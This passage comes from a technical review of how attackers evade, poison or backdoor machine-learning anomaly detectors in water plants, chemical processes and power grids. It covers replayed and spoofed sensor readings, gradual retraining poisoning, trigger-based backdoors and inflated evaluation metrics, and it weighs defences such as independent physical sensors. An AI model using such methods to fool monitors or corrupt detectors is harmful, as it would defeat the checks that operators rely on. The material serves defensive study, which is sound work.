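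The replay results mostly support the defender's argument. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 readings made the attack much easier to detect than leaving all 43 unchanged. On WADI, however, replaying only four readings cut the detection rate from 68% to 44%, so Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings is too broad.

The white-box attacker also does worse when it can change fewer readings, as expected from the argument, but it still needs very few. Changing four of WADI's 82 readings was enough to reduce the detection rate to 12%. This is probably because the detector averages its error over all the readings. If four readings account for most of the error, correcting them brings the average below the threshold, even if they still conflict slightly with other sensors.

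The researchers chose in hindsight which readings to alter, picking those that had been most useful in hiding each attack. A real attacker may have to use whichever sensors they can reach. But when Erba and colleagues limited the attacker to the sensors of a single PLC, the white-box detection rates were still only 34% on BATADAL and 12% on WADI.

These rates are per record, so a rate of 12% doesn't mean that 88% of attacks went unnoticed. A ten-minute attack on WADI produces 600 records, and flagging a few of them might be enough to alert an operator. There is clearer evidence from a live test on the WADI plant, where the detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they weren't concealed and none when they were, with either white-box or black-box concealment. In this test, the simulated attacker could alter every reading the detector received. Computing the black-box changes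 took about 5 ms, well within the 10 seconds between sets of readings.

The black-box attacker also needed little data. With 16 hours of normal WADI data, the attack lowered the detection rate to 24% according to the published table, or to 50% according to the paper's appendix. The method also worked on BATADAL against two other types of neural network. When the attacker altered all the readings, their detection rates fell from 63% to 12% and from 67% to 18%.

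### One false reading with two jobs

Kravchik and Shabtai reached a more hopeful conclusion, probably because their attacker acts at a different point, falsifying readings before they reach the PLC. The PLC and the detector therefore receive the same false values, so each value must mislead the PLC and also look normal to the detector.

The attacker's aims of causing damage and avoiding detection can conflict. To make the tank overflow, the attacker has to keep the reported level low so that the PLC leaves the inlet valve open. But the flow meter shows water entering, so the low reading doesn't match the rise that the detector predicts. If the attacker lets the reported level rise, the PLC closes the valve and the tank doesn't overflow.

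Kravchik and Shabtai took 18 recorded SWaT attacks that relied on false sensor values and searched for versions that would evade their detector. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and found that the attacker could evade detection only by giving up the intended physical effect. But they used recorded data, so they couldn't observe what the altered readings would have done to the plant. They also point out that attacks outside the recording might be easier to conceal.

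An attacker's options therefore depend on where the detector gets its data. A detector at the historian, which Erba and Tippenhauer call the natural place for one because all the data come together there, lets an attacker send true values to the controller and false ones to the detector. If the detector reads the controller's own input instead, the attacker can't do this unless malicious software is running on the controller.

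### Readings that ignore physics

A detector can miss an inconsistency even when the physics makes one unavoidable. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors on crude false readings, replacing each sensor's value with its long-term average, random values around that average, or old recordings. None of these substitutions requires knowledge of the plant's physics or the detector's settings.

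| Detector | What it checks | No spoofing | Constant averages | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | One SWaT level sensor over time | 63% | 6% | 7% |
| Learned rules (Feng and colleagues) | Relations among BATADAL's 43 readings, and their changes | 47% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Prediction with CUSUM (Urbina and colleagues) | One BATADAL pressure sensor over time | 28% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Support vector machine (Chen and colleagues) | Three sensors together, now and 100 steps later | 100% | 100% | 0% |

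The percentages are detection rates when the attacker could alter every reading the detector used. Three of the detectors failed against constant values, which a person looking at a trend line would probably notice at once.

The learned rules failed because many of them apply only when something happens, such as a pump starting. With constant readings, the plant seems to stand still, so no rule applies. Holding just four of the 43 readings constant cut the detection rate to about 1%. Some impossible values also went undetected because no rule covered them.

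The CUSUM detector missed a constant value near the average because such a value is easy to predict and leaves almost no residual. Random values with the sensor's normal spread set off its alarm, but halving the spread reduced the detection rate to 0.5%. The detector was evidently measuring how predictable the signal was, which is only loosely related to whether water could behave that way.

The fourth detector, a support vector machine, learns a boundary between two kinds of data. It withstood every attack except a replay of all three sensors, and still caught 77% of the attack records when the attacker replayed only two. Erba and Tippenhauer then retrained it without the later readings, and constant values evaded it completely. With one sensor instead of three, it failed against every kind of spoofing. A version trained only on normal data was as robust as the original, so the detector's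 strength seems to come from combining several sensors with their changes over time.

This supports the defender's argument, but only for detectors that learn the physical relations. The successful detector checked only three sensors, its data came from a simulator, and the researchers didn't test it against computed adversarial examples. They also had to rebuild two of the other detectors from published descriptions, and couldn't reproduce the original results for the learned rules on SWaT or WADI.

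### An attacker who copies the correlations

*SAGE* (Biehler, Zhong and Shi, 2021) considers an insider who tries to do as much damage as possible through small, gradual changes that take few resources. It simulates a steel mill where four control values set the gap between the rollers and the force on them in two directions.

In one version of the attack, each control value stayed close to normal data, but the correlations between the values changed. A deep neural network detected this attack with 94.6% accuracy, while the six other detectors scored between 45.8% and 67.1%. Biehler and colleagues then made the attack match the normal variation over time as well, which also removed nearly all of the difference in correlations. The neural network's accuracy dropped to 49.6% on a test set with equal numbers of normal and attacked records, and its published scores imply that it classified every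 record the same way. The best of the other detectors reached 62.3%.

The attack did about as much damage after this change. Biehler and colleagues say its main limitation is that the attacker must know the monitoring method in advance, and suggest that a defender could keep changing the method. That might help less than they hope, because the attack on the mill copied general statistics of normal data and wasn't tailored to any of the seven detectors.

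In the same experiment, the control values looked normal while the thickness of the steel went far outside its usual limits. The detectors apparently received only the control values. A thickness gauge that the insider couldn't alter would have exposed the attack without any machine learning.

Hand-written or derived rules have a similar weakness, as the 2026 tests on SWaT with an attacker who knew the rules showed.

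### Choosing thresholds against the best hidden attack

Even if a capable attacker can always hide something, engineers can try to limit how much. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* models the threshold selection outlined earlier as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to thresholds first and the attacker then responds.

Write y for the true readings, ỹ for the reported ones and c for a critical sensor, such as the pressure in a reactor. An attacker who wants the controller to let the pressure rise solves

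$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \tilde y_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde y_s - f_s(\tilde y_{-s})| \le \tau_s \ \text{ for every checked sensor } s$$

while altering no more than B sensors. Here fₛ predicts sensor s from the others, and τₛ is its threshold.

Suppose the predicted pressure falls by 0.5 when a flow reading falls by 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the prediction is currently exact. An attacker who can alter only the pressure reading can lower it by up to 0.1. If the attacker can also lower the flow reading by 0.6, the predicted pressure drops by 0.3, and the reported pressure can drop by up to 0.4. A check on the flow reading would limit how far the attacker could shift the prediction this way.

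The researchers tested the idea on the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, with predictors for five critical sensors. Each predictor took readings from 36 other sensors and nine control signals as input. These 36 sensors had no predictors of their own, so an attacker who controlled some of them could use their readings in the same way as the flow reading above.

Neural networks predicted sensor readings more accurately than linear regression, but they often let much larger attacks go undetected. This is probably because a network's output can change more steeply in some directions, so an attacker could shift its prediction further with the same change to the inputs. Averaging the two kinds of prediction didn't solve the problem. The model with the smallest error on normal data therefore isn't necessarily the best defence.

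To choose thresholds, the researchers repeatedly computed the best attack on each critical sensor. They then lowered the threshold where the attack did the most damage and raised it where it did the least, keeping the total number of false alarms about the same. In the simulation, they ended up with a stricter check on the liquid level in one vessel and a looser one on the reactor's temperature, and the worst hidden attack became significantly less harmful. They tuned only the linear detectors this way, and they assumed that the defender had correctly estimated which sensors an attacker could alter.

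### When the readings contain no evidence

Some attacks leave no trace at all in the available measurements. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the readings at time t when the plant starts in state x₀ and the attacker applies the manipulation u. Suppose that another starting state x₂, without any attack, would give exactly the same readings:

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for every time } t$$

A detector that receives only these readings cannot distinguish the attack from the legitimate operation it imitates, so it will raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

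For a linear system, in which effects simply add up, subtracting one side from the other gives

$$y(x_1 - x_2, u, t) = 0 \quad \text{for every time } t$$

The effects of the manipulation and of the difference between the starting states cancel out in every measurement. Control engineers call this hidden behaviour the system's zero dynamics. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves that an attack is undetectable exactly when it affects only the zero dynamics.

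For example, two water tanks might sit on a single scale, with their total weight as the only measurement. An attacker who secretly pumps water from one tank to the other can fill the second past its safe level without changing the scale's reading. A level gauge in either tank would reveal the transfer, but a better model of the scale's readings would not.

The same paper shows that a static detector, which checks one moment at a time, can't detect any attack that changes only the plant's physical behaviour. A draining tank has a possible level at each moment, and only the sequence of levels shows that something is wrong. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) finds that a detector that follows a power grid over time does better than a static one, possibly with fewer measurements. These findings fit with the support vector machine's failure when Erba and Tippenhauer removed its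 later readings.

Engineers can use these theorems to look for serious undetectable attacks in a mathematical model of the plant before they choose a detector. The theorems don't imply that every plant has such an attack, but if one exists, the money is better spent on another sensor than on another machine-learning model.

### How many false sensors can a plant tolerate?

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) is about how many sensors an attacker can corrupt before the plant's true state becomes impossible to recover.

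The answer depends on observability, which means that a system's readings over time are enough to work out its state. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the state of a linear system without noise can be worked out despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

The number is 2q because two explanations of the same readings may involve different faulty sensors. Each explanation involves at most q faulty sensors, so together they involve at most 2q. The remaining sensors are accurate under both explanations. If those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state. If those sensors don't determine it, an attacker can make a false state look as plausible as the true one.

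Take two tanks with steady levels A and B. The five sensors measure A, B, A + B, A − B and A + 2B, so any two of them are enough to calculate both levels. The true levels are A = 2 and B = 1:

| Sensor | True reading | One altered | Two altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| A + B | 3 | **5** | **5** |
| A − B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + 2B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With one altered sensor, the true levels fit four readings and no other pair of levels fits more than two, so the operator can identify the false sensor and ignore it. With two altered sensors, the true levels fit only three readings, those for A, A − B and A + 2B. The levels A = 2 and B = 3 also fit three readings, those for A, B and A + B, so the operator cannot tell from the readings which pair is correct.

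The rule predicts this result. For q = 1, removing any two sensors leaves three, which is enough. For q = 2, removing four leaves only one, which can't determine two levels. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) expresses the same condition as a formula. If there are p sensors and any θ of them determine the state, then

$$q < \frac{p - \theta + 1}{2}$$

With p = 5 and θ = 2, q must be less than 2.

The operator could still detect that something was wrong if three sensors were altered. A false pair of levels agrees with the true pair on at most one sensor, so an attacker must alter at least four sensors to make all five readings fit a false pair. With five sensors, the operator can therefore detect three false readings but correct only one, which matches the halving of the distance in Tramèr's proof.

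In general, a plant's true state can't be recovered once an attacker controls half of its sensors, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) explains. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) claims that recovery is sometimes possible beyond this limit. The claim seems to require that competing explanations involve the same corrupted sensors, which would exclude ties like the one in the table. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a recent survey, still gives half as the limit. It also defends the assumption that the corrupted sensors stay the same, arguing that an attacker usually needs much longer than one step of the calculation to take control of another sensor.

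When the condition holds, an engineer can pass the recovered state to an ordinary controller, which then keeps working during the attack. A defending model that only rejects inputs can't provide this. But finding the false sensors may take a lot of computing. SWaT has 24 sensors with continuous readings, so if five are false, there are 42,504 possible sets of five to consider. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) use a logic solver to reduce this search. They also derive the stricter condition that applies when the attacker manipulates pumps and valves as well as sensors.

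Real plants rarely have this much redundancy at every point. SWaT's first tank has one level sensor, and the flow meters around it show only how the level changes. If the reported level has been 100 mm too low since the start of the recording, it agrees with the flow meters throughout.

### A check the attacker can't reach

Erba and Tippenhauer compare a plant under attack to a public square where someone replays old security-camera footage. Anyone who can check the weather or daylight independently can notice that the footage doesn't match. They also describe SAVIOR, a detector for autonomous vehicles that needs correct data from at least one pair of sensor and actuator. If the attacker falsifies the data from every pair, SAVIOR has nothing reliable to check it against.

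Counting sensors can be misleading because their independence depends on how an attacker gains access to them. In the five-sensor example, the plant tolerates one false sensor. If two of the sensors report through the same PLC, an attacker who takes over that PLC can create the tie in the table with a single break-in. Moving one of the two to a separate PLC could help more than adding a sixth sensor to the shared one.

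Engineers can also protect the signals. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would stop their attacks on data sent between the PLC and the supervisory computer, though it would hinder normal operation. Many industrial devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. Even with authentication, an attacker could interfere with the sensor itself or use malicious software to alter the data on the detector's computer.

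An independent measurement also helps protect the defending model itself. Adding a third model to watch the defending model, and a fourth to watch the third, is less useful if they all receive the same readings, because the whole chain still amounts to one detector that turns those readings into a verdict. The extra models may find evidence that the first one missed, but only if the readings contain it.

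Suppose an attacker on the plant's network replays normal readings perfectly while the tank overflows. However many models use those readings, their false positive and miss rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing. A float switch at the rim of the tank, wired directly to a horn, can still detect the overflow. If the horn sounds in 99% of overflows and 0.1% of normal records, its false positive and miss rates add up to 1.1%. The switch doesn't need another model to protect it from this attacker, because no message on the network can move the float.

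An attacker with a ladder could still tie the float down. The regress ends only for attackers without physical access, and stopping the others depends on locks and regular inspections. Those can fail too, but a lock is easier to check than a learned model, which nobody can test on every input an attacker might send.

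## Can the defending model be corrupted while it learns?

The attackers described so far did not change the defending model but looked for inputs it would accept. An attacker who can tamper with its training data can change what it accepts. If engineers train the model only once, the attacker has one opportunity to do this, but many detectors in plants keep learning, and every round of training is another opportunity.

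### Why plants retrain their detectors

Pumps wear out, water gets colder in winter, and operators change the levels at which pumps switch on. Engineers call this gradual change concept drift, and it can cause false alarms even without an attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of two recordings from the same testbed, in which drift made a detector trained on the older data useless.

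Retraining on recent sensor data keeps the detector up to date, but it also lets someone who can falsify a sensor's readings influence the detector without access to the computer it runs on. Plants can exclude readings that set off an alarm, which keeps crude falsifications out of the training data but lets small ones in.

A classifier trained on adversarial examples can also be corrupted. The defenders compute the adversarial examples themselves, but they take the clean examples from the plant. If an attacker has already altered some of the plant's data, the classifier learns to treat such alterations as clean.

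### How the alarm limit drifts

Suppose a simple detector accepts any tank level within 50 mm of a learned centre, m. Once a month, engineers move the centre halfway towards x̄, the average of that month's accepted readings:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{m_{\text{old}} + \bar{x}}{2}$$

The centre starts at 600 mm, so a reading above 650 mm sets off the alarm. An attacker wants the detector to accept a false reading of 800 mm, and reports a level 40 mm above the current centre each month:

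| Retrainings | Centre | Highest accepted reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 mm | 650 mm |
| 1 | 620 mm | 670 mm |
| 4 | 680 mm | 730 mm |
| 8 | 760 mm | 810 mm |

After eight months the detector accepts 800 mm, and none of the false readings has set off an alarm. But it now rejects anything below 710 mm, including the original level of 600 mm. If the attacker stops falsifying the sensor, the true readings will cause alarms.

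To avoid this, the attacker has to train the detector to accept a false pattern as normal while it still accepts the true one. This is impossible if the detector uses a single centre, but a neural network can learn several patterns as normal.

### A detector that resisted

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could poison an autoencoder without being noticed by doing it gradually. The autoencoder looks for attacks on a plant, and a similar one could serve as a defending model.

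The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain, and who could falsify readings before they reached the PLC and the detector. Only data that raised no alarm entered the training set. They counted the poisoning as successful if the retrained detector missed the planned attack and still raised no alarms on clean data. They tried two methods of choosing the false data. One moved step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack, and the other calculated which data would shift the model most.

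On artificial wave signals, both methods could hide moderate changes, though this sometimes took more false samples than there were genuine training samples. When the detector worked with short overlapping windows, as plant detectors usually do, neither method could make it accept a significant rise above the signal's normal maximum.

The researchers then took ten SWaT attacks that involved false sensor values. At their original size, they could hide none of them. They reduced the attacks and found versions of four that the detector missed. The sizes in the table are on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1:

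| SWaT attack | Original size | Largest hidden version | What then blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16: third-stage tank, falling level | 0.893 | 0.551 | Two more signals |
| 31: fourth-stage tank, low level | 0.769 | 0.35 | A stricter threshold |
| 33: first tank, high level | 0.582 | 0.41 | Two more signals |
| 36: first tank, very low level | 1.213 | 0.41 | Two more signals |

Attack 31 needed no poisoning because the reduced version was already below the detector's threshold, so the poisoning worked on only three attacks. It stopped working when the researchers gave the detector two related signals, such as the states of a valve and a pump.

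Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that these detectors are hard to manipulate because data from a physical process have a strong internal structure. They add that the model's small size may also have helped, because any change to its few parameters affects its response to clean data.

### The same type of detector gives way

Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported nearly the opposite, using the same type of detector and the same assumptions about the attacker. They tried to hide seven SWaT attacks, all on tank levels, from detectors that read windows of 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps. The step-by-step method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and window length, and the calculated one in 20. Successful poisoning needed between 1 and 39 false samples, each a long sequence of readings.

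In the earlier study, adding the inlet valve and the pump to the level and flow readings protected the first tank against attacks 33 and 36. The later detector used the same four signals, but the step-by-step poisoning method still hid both attacks at every window length.

The later paper doesn't discuss the earlier one, but the two designs suggest some reasons. Both studies used an alarm threshold of 0.2 on the artificial signals. The signal ran from −1 to 1 in the first study and from −0.5 to 0.5 in the second, so the second detector tolerated an error twice as large relative to the signal's range.

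On SWaT, the threshold was the same relative to the normal range, but the attack data differed. The original recording contains the falsified levels but not the true ones. Kravchik and colleagues judged that trying to reconstruct the true values would distort the experiment, so they applied the same kinds of manipulation to clean data. This removed any other differences between attack days and normal days, which may have made the attacks easier to hide. The attacks may also have been milder. In the earlier study, the false level in attack 32 reached 1.814 on a scale where normal readings went no higher than 1. In the later study, attack 32 changed the level by 1.0, the full width of the normal range.

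The later result is more relevant to a cautious operator, because it shows that adding a few related signals doesn't guarantee protection. But it doesn't show that poisoning a working plant is easy. On artificial signals, many of the attacks needed several times as much false data as genuine training data. Planning one attack could take up to seven hours, because the researchers allowed up to 300 calculation steps, each of which took between 28 and 84 seconds.

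Both studies also used recorded data, so no controller reacted to the false readings. In a working plant, a PLC that receives a level reading 40 mm too high may let the true level fall lower than it should, until the reported level returns to its usual range. The attacker then has to choose new false readings to keep the drift going.

Kravchik and colleagues extended the work in 2022 and included a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, in which the controller does react. They report that this test showed the challenges of poisoning a controlled process. Their method for this process required five steps and two additional neural networks.

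### A backdoor in a grid's fault detector

A backdoor changes a detector's output only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present, unlike gradual poisoning, which changes how the detector treats a range of readings. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a backdoor in a model that finds faults in an electricity grid.

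The data came from a simulation of the IEEE 123-bus system, a standard model of a local distribution network. The simulation covered normal operation, excessive voltages and voltage drops. The fault detector compares the electrical data with written descriptions of the grid's condition and picks the closest match.

In this scenario, the attacker takes part in the training. The attacker uses a second neural network to slightly alter some records of normal operation, which keep their correct label, "no fault". The detector learns to associate these changes with "no fault". During a real fault, the attacker uses the same network to alter the data so that the detector reports "no fault". Someone checking the training labels would find no mistakes.

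Jean and Kuniyilh say the attack succeeds even when only 10% of the training data are poisoned, and that it becomes more effective as the share rises. However, they present the results as charts of F1 scores and don't state a success rate. They also don't report how a detector without the backdoor classifies the altered fault data. If that detector also missed the faults, the attack's success would be due at least partly to evasion rather than poisoning.

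The study assumes an attacker such as a dishonest supplier or someone who controls part of the training process. An outsider with one compromised sensor couldn't train the detector and the trigger network together. The study doesn't test any defences.

### Why an accuracy test misses it

On clean data, the detector with the backdoor had an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary one. If a share s of the test records contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

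$$A = (1-s)\,A_{\text{clean}} + s\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so s is zero and the second term disappears. Even if one record in 1,000 contained the trigger and the detector misclassified all of those records, its accuracy would fall only from 84% to 83.9%.

The three-point difference from the ordinary detector wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because an operator who buys a detector has no clean copy to compare it with. Also, with 500 test records, the measured accuracy can vary by about three points in either direction by chance.

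Searching for the trigger is impractical because there are too many combinations of readings to test. In the grid study, the trigger also varies from record to record.

Engineers can get more protection by controlling who trains the model and adding a check that doesn't depend on it. A grid normally keeps its voltage between about 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value, so an alarm set at those limits can catch a voltage drop even if the learned detector classifies it as normal. An attacker who had corrupted the detector would then also have to falsify the voltage readings to keep them within the limits.

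### Keeping a reference that doesn't drift

Engineers can store clean data from before the plant went online and test each retrained detector on it. This test offers little protection against the attacker in the two 2020 studies, who already had to avoid alarms on clean data. Whenever the poisoned detector raised such alarms, the attacker mixed in clean samples until the alarms stopped.

A stored collection of attacks should be more useful. If a retrained detector misses an attack that the previous version caught, engineers have a reason to reject the new version. Neither study tested this check. It would work best when the planned attack resembles one in the collection, and it wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the collection contained the trigger.

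Another option is to limit how far the detector can change. In the tank example, a limit of 5 mm per retraining would lengthen the attack from eight months to 30, but wouldn't stop it. A limit of 60 mm on the total distance from the original centre would stop it, because the detector would never accept a reading above 710 mm. However, an engineer would have to confirm any larger genuine change by hand.

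Kravchik and colleagues built a crude version of a total limit into their detector. Its last layer could output only values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as that of the normal data. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector could never accept a reading above 1.2, however long the poisoning went on.

They also tested three other measures:

- **A lower threshold.** With a threshold of 0.2, attack 16 needed only one or two false samples at every window length. With 0.1, neither method could hide it from detectors with windows of 10 or more time steps. The researchers found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms.
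- **Longer windows.** These usually forced the attacker to supply more false data. They lowered the detector's F1 on ordinary SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831.
- **Two detectors.** On artificial signals, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took eight false samples against a detector with a short window and five against one with a long window. Hiding it from both took 62.

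The last result supports using more than one model, but the attacker still succeeded. Both detectors learned from the same falsified data.

### Comparing the model with physics

Physical laws don't change when an attacker falsifies a sensor's readings, so a model that keeps learning can use them as a reference. Nijsse and colleagues used rules based on such laws to keep tampered batches out of shared training data. This worked until the attacker in their study adjusted the readings to fit the rules.

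*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) changes a plant's network addresses every few minutes so that an intruder can't map the network. A badly timed change can delay a command to a pump or valve, so a digital twin, a learned model of the plant, forecasts how each change would affect the process and blocks the dangerous ones. The twin retrains on the plant's records, and the simulated attacker can poison up to 10% of them.

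To protect the twin, BALLAST compares the change in a tank's volume V with the flows in and out:

$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - Q_{\text{in}} + Q_{\text{out}}\right|$$

The volume comes from the level sensor. The flows come from the commands to the inlet valve and the outlet pump, with nominal rates of 2.5 and 1.8 m³ an hour. If both are on, the volume should rise by 0.7 m³ an hour. The balance fails if r exceeds 0.35 m³ an hour. BALLAST combines this result with the twin's forecasts:

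| Twin and sensors | Mass balance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Fails | The sensor data are false and the twin has learned to expect them |
| Diverge within an hour | Holds | The twin is wrong, possibly because of poisoning |
| Diverge over weeks | Holds | The equipment has probably worn, so the twin needs maintenance |

With this protection, the attack's success rate fell from 78.5% to 12.1%. An attack succeeded if the poisoned twin approved a network change that took the process outside its safe range.

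This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single preprint whose experiments used network emulation software and a simulator of SWaT, with no industrial hardware. The preprint reports 100 trials for each type of attack, but 100 trials that each succeed or fail can't produce a rate of 78.5% or 12.1%. The figures may be averages over several attempts per trial, or there may be a mistake. If the true count was about 12 successes in 100, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 7% and 20%. The preprint also doesn't report how often the poisoning check raises a false alarm.

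Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings and the command records together so that the mass balance still holds. An attacker could also falsify the readings slowly enough to stay within the check's tolerance. A false trend of just under 0.35 m³ an hour would pass, and after four hours the reported volume could be wrong by 1.4 m³, more than half an hour's normal inflow. A running total such as CUSUM would limit this error.

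The researchers haven't tested the check on worn equipment either, because they simulated wear by changing the twin but not the simulated plant. A pump that had lost 20% of its flow would move 0.36 m³ an hour less than its nominal rate, which is just enough to make the mass balance fail. Once the twin had learned the new flow, BALLAST would report the worn pump as poisoning.

Engineers would therefore have to update the nominal flows from time to time. If they calculate the new values from the plant's recent sensor data, an attacker can shift those values gradually too. Measuring the pump's flow with a separate portable meter would avoid this.

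## How far can the published detection rates be trusted?

Even an uncorrupted defending model may do much worse in a plant than in its published test, because the test was easier. Most shortcuts in such tests make the defence look stronger than it is, though a few make it look weaker.

### Sixty attacked seconds in a day

Suppose a plant records 86,400 sets of readings in a day and an attacker alters 60 of them. A defending model that flags 99% of altered sets and 1% of harmless ones would flag about 59 altered sets and 863 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged sets that were altered, would be about 6%. On test data with equal numbers of each, such as the data Jia and colleagues used, the same model would have a precision of 99%.

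Public datasets can inflate a detector's precision almost as much. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection. The public dataset used most often in these papers, Morris-Gas, comes from a miniature gas pipeline. Of its 214,580 network messages, 60,048 (28%) are attacks. On this dataset, a detector with the rates above would have a precision of 97%.

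The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half the flags in the first example to be justified. Engineers might try to get there by sounding the alarm only after three flags in a row, which would still report a one-minute attack within seconds. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 12 days.

But harmless but unusual events, such as a pump starting up, tend to last for a while. If the 863 false flags came in runs of ten seconds, waiting for three flags in a row would prevent none of the false alarms, and the operator would get about 86 a day. Predicting how often the alarm will sound therefore takes more than a false positive rate for single records. It requires running the model on days of continuous normal data and counting the alarms.

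### Records that no traffic could produce

Network intrusion detectors usually classify a table of statistics computed from the traffic, and many researchers simulate an attack by changing numbers in that table. Han and colleagues object that the computation can't be reversed, so an attacker who finds numbers that fool the detector may be unable to produce traffic that matches them.

A high detection rate for attacks that edit a table of traffic measurements is poor evidence that a model would detect attacks that change the traffic itself. For example, if a sender transmits ten packets in ten seconds, the table lists ten packets, ten seconds and a rate of one packet per second. An attack on the table might lower the rate to 0.8 and leave the other two numbers unchanged. No traffic has that combination, and a defending model could detect it by dividing packets by seconds. An attacker who slows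 the packets themselves to that rate needs 12.5 seconds to send them, so the three numbers are consistent and the same check would not detect the attack.

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha and colleagues) groups features by how much control the attacker has over them. The attacker directly controls the duration of a connection and the number of packets and bytes sent, and so indirectly controls the rates and totals calculated from them. The attacker cannot control the number of packets that come back, the protocol or the port numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) also notes that some features can take only certain values, such as yes or no.

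Tests that alter the feature table directly can also make a detector look too weak. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors against a simulated attacker that could change the features this way. Attacks succeeded much more often against detectors with 123 features than against those with 30. According to the paper, having more features lets an attack spread small changes over many minor ones. A real attacker may be unable to change many of these, in which case the detectors with more features are less vulnerable than the test suggests.

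The problem is smaller for a plant's raw readings, because an attacker who controls the messages from a level sensor can report almost any level, so the attacker could also send the changed numbers in the recording. For cameras, the strongest evidence comes from tests like the one by Man and colleagues, who displayed misleading images in front of a moving vehicle.

### Neighbouring seconds on both sides of the split

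Test data that researchers choose at random from a recording of a plant will closely resemble the training data, because the plant hardly changes from one second to the next.

If an attack lasts ten minutes and produces 600 records, a random split that puts 70% of records into the training set will put about 420 of the attack's records there and 180 in the test set. More than 99% of those test records will be within two seconds of a training record. A program that stored the training data and copied the label of the closest record could score almost perfectly on this test, but it might still be useless against a later attack.

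The overlap is worse for detectors that read windows of data. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cut SWaT's data into 100-second windows that start ten seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 90% of their readings. Splitting such windows randomly into training and test sets would put mostly the same readings in both. They avoided this problem by training on a separate recording of normal operation.

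The two most popular industrial datasets are hard to split fairly into training and test data. According to Lamberts and colleagues, Morris-Gas repeats its attacks, sometimes with slightly different settings, so a random split trains the model on near-copies of the test attacks. SWaT doesn't repeat its attacks, so researchers who train a classifier on them must either divide single attacks between training and test data or test the classifier on entirely new attacks. Testing on new attacks will usually give lower scores, but those scores are closer to what an operator needs to know.

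It isn't clear how much random splitting has inflated the results for defending models, including the accuracies of 0.99 that Jia and colleagues reported.

Information from the test data can also leak into a detector's settings, which an operator has to choose before an attack. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared seven published anomaly detectors with simple alternatives. Although they were unhappy with the field's usual practice, they followed it and gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest F1 on the test data. They also reported each detector's best result from several ways of scaling its errors. For GDN, a neural network that learns which sensors are related, the F1 on SWaT ranged from 0.685 to 0.810 depending on the scaling.

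### When one hit counts as a whole attack

Many F1 scores for plant anomaly detectors depend on a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one record during an attack, the rule counts every record of that attack as detected. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the idea is that a single alert may be enough for a timely response.

Here is its effect on an invented series of 13 seconds, in which 1 stands for an attacked or flagged second:

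| | Series | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | 0001111111000 | | | |
| Detector's flags | 0100100000010 | 33% | 14% | 0.20 |
| Flags after adjustment | 0101111111010 | 78% | 100% | 0.88 |

The detector found one of the seven attacked seconds and raised two false alarms. Point adjustment counts the other six seconds as detected too, which makes the false alarms look less important. This effect is stronger for longer attacks.

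The rule also ignores delay, so an alarm raised after a tank has overflowed counts as much as one raised in time to prevent it. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), the adjusted recall is 100% whether the detector flags the first three steps of an attack or three steps near its end.

Guessing does very well under this rule. If a program flags each second at random with probability q, its chance of hitting an attack of L seconds at least once is

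$$1 - (1-q)^L$$

With q = 0.01 and a ten-minute attack, the chance is 99.8%. The program, which reads no sensor data, then has an adjusted recall of nearly 100% and a false positive rate of 1%.

Sarfraz and colleagues included random guessing in their comparison. These are some of their results on SWaT:

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | Ordinary F1 |
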